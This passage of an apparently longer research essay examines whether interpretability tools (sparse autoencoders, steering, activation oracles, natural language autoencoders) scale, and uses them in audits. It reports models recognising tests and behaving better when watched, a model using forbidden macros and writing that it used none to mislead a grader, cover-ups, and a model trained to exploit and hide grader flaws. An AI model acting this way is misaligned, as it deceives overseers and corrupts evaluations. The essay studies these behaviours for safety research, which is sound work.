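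The two families differ in generality rather than in the resources they need, since a persona vector needs about as few as anything in the table. All four internal methods require someone to name the unwanted trait or capability in advance, while the advice data improved behaviour in situations nobody had targeted. Goodfire's breakdown of the gradient could in principle reveal traits nobody thought to look for, and data methods have no equivalent. The pirate example doesn't show this, because it was a deliberate demonstration. Showing it would require finding an unexpected trait in a real training run and preventing it.

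### Would internal methods improve with scale?

The existing results don't show a trend. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters left more sycophancy after steering but less hallucination, and they hadn't tuned the choice of layer for the larger model. A proper test needs something like the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an internal method lowers the failure rate to some level with $D_{\text{int}}$ tokens of training data, and the best method without internals needs $D_{\text{data}}$ tokens to reach the same level in a model with $N$ parameters. The data-equivalent gain is then

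$$g(N)=\frac{D_{\text{data}}}{D_{\text{int}}} .$$

Researchers could measure it in one model family at four sizes, from about 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. One team would hide an unwanted trait in the training data, and the teams testing each method would see neither the trait nor the final audit. The researchers would compare preventative steering and probe rewards with inoculation prompting, adapters and ethical advice, and count the compute used for labels and probes. Every method would have to preserve wanted skills equally well. The researchers would need about 4,700 audit conversations for each trained model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one.

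If $g$ on the hidden audit rose with model size and side effects did not grow, internal methods would be getting better as models grow. If $g$ fell towards 1, data alone would be catching up. The experiment should also include steering with a random vector of the same length and with the vector for an unrelated trait. If these worked as well as the right vector, the benefit would come from disturbing the network during training, and knowing what the vector represents would add nothing.

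## Do methods for reading model internals scale?

Anthropic has used some of these methods to audit its largest models, but no experiment has yet shown that they remain effective as models grow. Researchers also do less of the interpretation by hand and more through training, as Sutton's argument would lead us to expect. They first worked out circuits by hand, then trained networks to split activations into features, and now train language models to describe activations in words. As a result, people increasingly rely on one neural network to interpret another.

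### From circuits to features

To work out a circuit by hand, researchers pick a behaviour, guess which heads or neurons produce it, and remove those parts to see whether the behaviour changes. They found induction heads this way. Removing parts is a strong check on the guess, but researchers have to repeat the work for every new behaviour, and the study of Chinchilla described earlier took months on a single task.

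A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the parts instead. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_k$, each of length 1:

$$f_k=\max(0,\,w_k\cdot h+b_k),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_k f_k d_k .$$

Training minimizes

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k ,$$

so the SAE has to reproduce the activation while keeping the total strength of its features low. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first two with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, or only the third with strength 5. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty favours the single feature. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

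People still assume that activations are sums of directions and that only a few directions matter at once. Researchers can test this by replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ inside the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed, but said it was hard to find the right curve for converting the drop in performance into compute.

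The equivalent reduction in compute can grow with scale. By the Chinchilla formula given earlier, cutting training compute from $10^{23}$ operations to a tenth of that raises the loss by about 0.13 nats. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the same increase is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 57. An SAE that adds the same loss at every model size therefore misses more of what larger models learned from their extra training.

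### Simple baselines and the pragmatic turn

Researchers could accept poor reconstruction if SAEs were still useful. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, tested whether they were, using Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. SAEs were not competitive at either steering a model towards a concept or detecting one. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best methods for detection was to take the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which is also how persona vectors are computed.

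Researchers gave the simple methods an advantage by providing examples of the concept to look for. An SAE finds features without such examples, so its main attraction is that it can discover concepts nobody had thought of, which AxBench didn't measure.

The result on harmful intent mentioned earlier came from Nanda's team at DeepMind. According to the title of a post listed in the team's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, the team got negative results for SAEs and decided to give them lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a wider change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a safety problem, asks whether its skills give it an advantage there, and measures progress on tasks with clear results. If a prompt or a probe works better than an SAE, the team should use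 that instead.

This is a sensible response to AxBench, but it depends on choosing good tasks. A team can keep improving its score on a task that no longer represents the problem the team cares about.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Two Goodfire publications from late 2026 question whether SAEs were necessary. Researchers adopted them largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of this behavior on flaws in the early networks that researchers studied. Ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%.

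In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, and write a short description of each. From a description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text makes this test fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

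They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. For a model with a loss of 2.00, this increase is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute under the Chinchilla formula. That is much better than Bushnaq's estimate for SAEs, but the remaining activations still leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

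If these results hold up, they suggest a different way for interpretability to benefit from computation. Researchers would use more agents to run more experiments on the units the network already has, without first designing a better decomposition.

### Training a model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers train one. They take activations from conversations with a known property, for example because the assistant was instructed to bring up quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to answer questions about that property. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models in December 2025, found that oracles perform better if they are first trained to reconstruct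 text from activations.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for the most worrying cases. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle answered a question about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, though, so better training might help.

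Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, and ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

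They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation in the activations was missing from the reconstructions.

The objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. The summaries are a human prior, and the researchers say they introduce unknown biases.

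| Method | What people supply | What training supplies | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits by hand | The behaviour and the hypothesis | Nothing | Remove the parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparsity, number of features | The features | Reconstruction, steering |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | The answering model | New questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Example summaries, choice of layer | The descriptions | Reconstruction, edits to the text |

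### How far the descriptions can be trusted

The verbalizer's descriptions could in principle contain a hidden code that the reconstructor decodes. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited a description and used the change to steer the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This shows that the description at least partly captured something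 the model was using.

However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The descriptions became more informative with more training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout and the quality of the writing declined.

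These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Nobody can look up what a model was thinking.

### What audits have found

Potts's strongest example against interpretability in safety is GPT-4o's sycophancy, which people found and fixed without any publicly known use of the model's internals. Potts wrote in August 2025 that it would have been convincing if interpretability had played a meaningful role. If Potts had to vouch for a model's safety, Potts would rely mainly on large teams searching for bad behaviour and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests stop working.

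Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, behaved almost perfectly in Anthropic's tests of misalignment, but it sometimes remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that represented this suspicion and suppressed them, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. Its good scores had partly depended on recognizing the tests, so they were less reliable evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The researchers used ordinary steering, which didn't require them to understand the whole network. Nanda uses this as the opening case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

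A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6 by applying the verbalizer to 50 random tokens from each response. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed signs of suspicion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as one would expect.

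In one blackmail test, however, the verbalizer detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the suspicion appears in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 has about a 78% chance of including none of them. But the verbalizer failed to mention the suspicion even when describing tokens right next to where it was written.

Other findings from 2026 come closer to the success Potts wanted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, which led the researchers to suspect bad training data. They then found training examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in its original language. As with GPT-4o, people noticed the behaviour first, but this time reading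 the model's internals helped find the cause.

In training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Descriptions of the model's internals mentioned a grader that this line might mislead, but its written output did not mention one. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that SAE features for concealment and backdoors were also active during two cover-ups by earlier versions. Here the internals added evidence about why the model acted as it did, which was unclear from its behaviour alone.

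The most direct comparison of the verbalizer and SAEs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find this underlying cause of the model's habits. With the verbalizer, agents could succeed without access to the model's training data. Whatever other tools the agents had, SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

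Even here, the verbalizer added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining text, which described the flaws openly, though it helped agents that could search all of the model's training data. The output of a verbalizer trained on a later layer didn't mention the underlying cause, so someone who chose that layer could have missed it. All the audits were of a single altered model, so they don't establish a general success rate.

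### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had made a change similar to DeepMind's. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built by breaking them into understandable components. It now prioritizes research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it keeps some basic science on how models think and how their training generalizes.

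One reason is that a model's output may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and researchers want to know in advance what a given kind of training will do.

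A Chinese article on the news site Sina, *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), summarizes the update and reports that Anthropic doesn't yet consider activation monitoring reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The company uses it to catch problems that other monitoring might miss.

SAEs remain part of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to check the verbalizer's explanation of why Opus 4.6 had ignored a calculator's wrong answer, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new version of SAEs that averages over whole turns of a conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

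The two teams' decisions partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argued against aiming for complete explanations of large models. But both teams still study the models' internals, and have turned to narrower questions, for which a partial answer can be useful.

### What a learned reader costs

A verbalizer should benefit from scale in a way that hand analysis can't. It starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a more capable model produces a more capable verbalizer. A verbalizer can also use information that isn't stored as a simple direction, which SAEs and probes may miss.

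This ability also makes a verbalizer harder to trust. A probe does little more than add up numbers, but a verbalizer might decode part of a story from an activation and fabricate the rest. A verbalizer that is a copy of the model may also share the model's blind spots. For example, a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour even when simpler tools can detect that trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, then check those explanations by other means, such as searching the training data. These checks limit the damage from false descriptions, but they can't reveal problems that the descriptions never mention.

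Compute is another limit. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took about 576 GPU-hours. After that, reading one token means generating a description of about 500 tokens, so reading a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for reading as for generation, it can examine only one token in 50,000. This ratio doesn't improve with model size unless the descriptions get shorter. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every token.

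### Testing whether reading keeps pace

Published results don't show how the ability to read model internals changes with scale. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer had a lower fraction of variance explained (FVE) than the verbalizers for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions revealed. The three verbalizers had different amounts of training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. A language model given only the original text would also do well on all five tests.

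Since the main worry is reasoning that models don't write down, a benchmark could use problems with known intermediate steps. Suppose a model starts with 7, multiplies by 3, subtracts 5 and doubles the result, writing only the final answer, 32. A method that reads only the activations should report 21 and 16. But it might get these numbers by reading the problem from the activations and solving it again, so the model's mistakes are the most informative cases. If the model computed 22 instead of 21 and answered 34, the method should report 22. Researchers could confirm that the model used this value by changing it in the activations and checking that the answer changed too.

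They would repeat this across several sizes of one model family and compare the longest chain the model can solve silently with the longest chain the reader can recover. If the model went from three steps to eight while the reader stayed at three, the reader would be falling behind the model, even if the FVE had improved.

Recovering arithmetic doesn't show that a reader can find a hidden goal, so the benchmark would also need blind audits. In an audit Anthropic ran, one team trained a model with a hidden fault and four other teams looked for it. A larger version would use many faults and include some normal models to measure false alarms. Some of the faulty models should also be trained to evade the reader. Telling an 80% success rate from a 50% one would take about 39 faulty models per method at each model size. Auditors who see only outputs should get as much compute as those with a reader,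 including the compute used to train it.

Methods for reading model internals would be keeping pace if, as models grew, their success rates held steady and their false alarms didn't increase while they used a fixed share of the model's compute. If auditors who see only outputs caught up with auditors who have internal access, that access would be less necessary for larger models. If both groups got worse, developers would be losing their ability to check the models they build.
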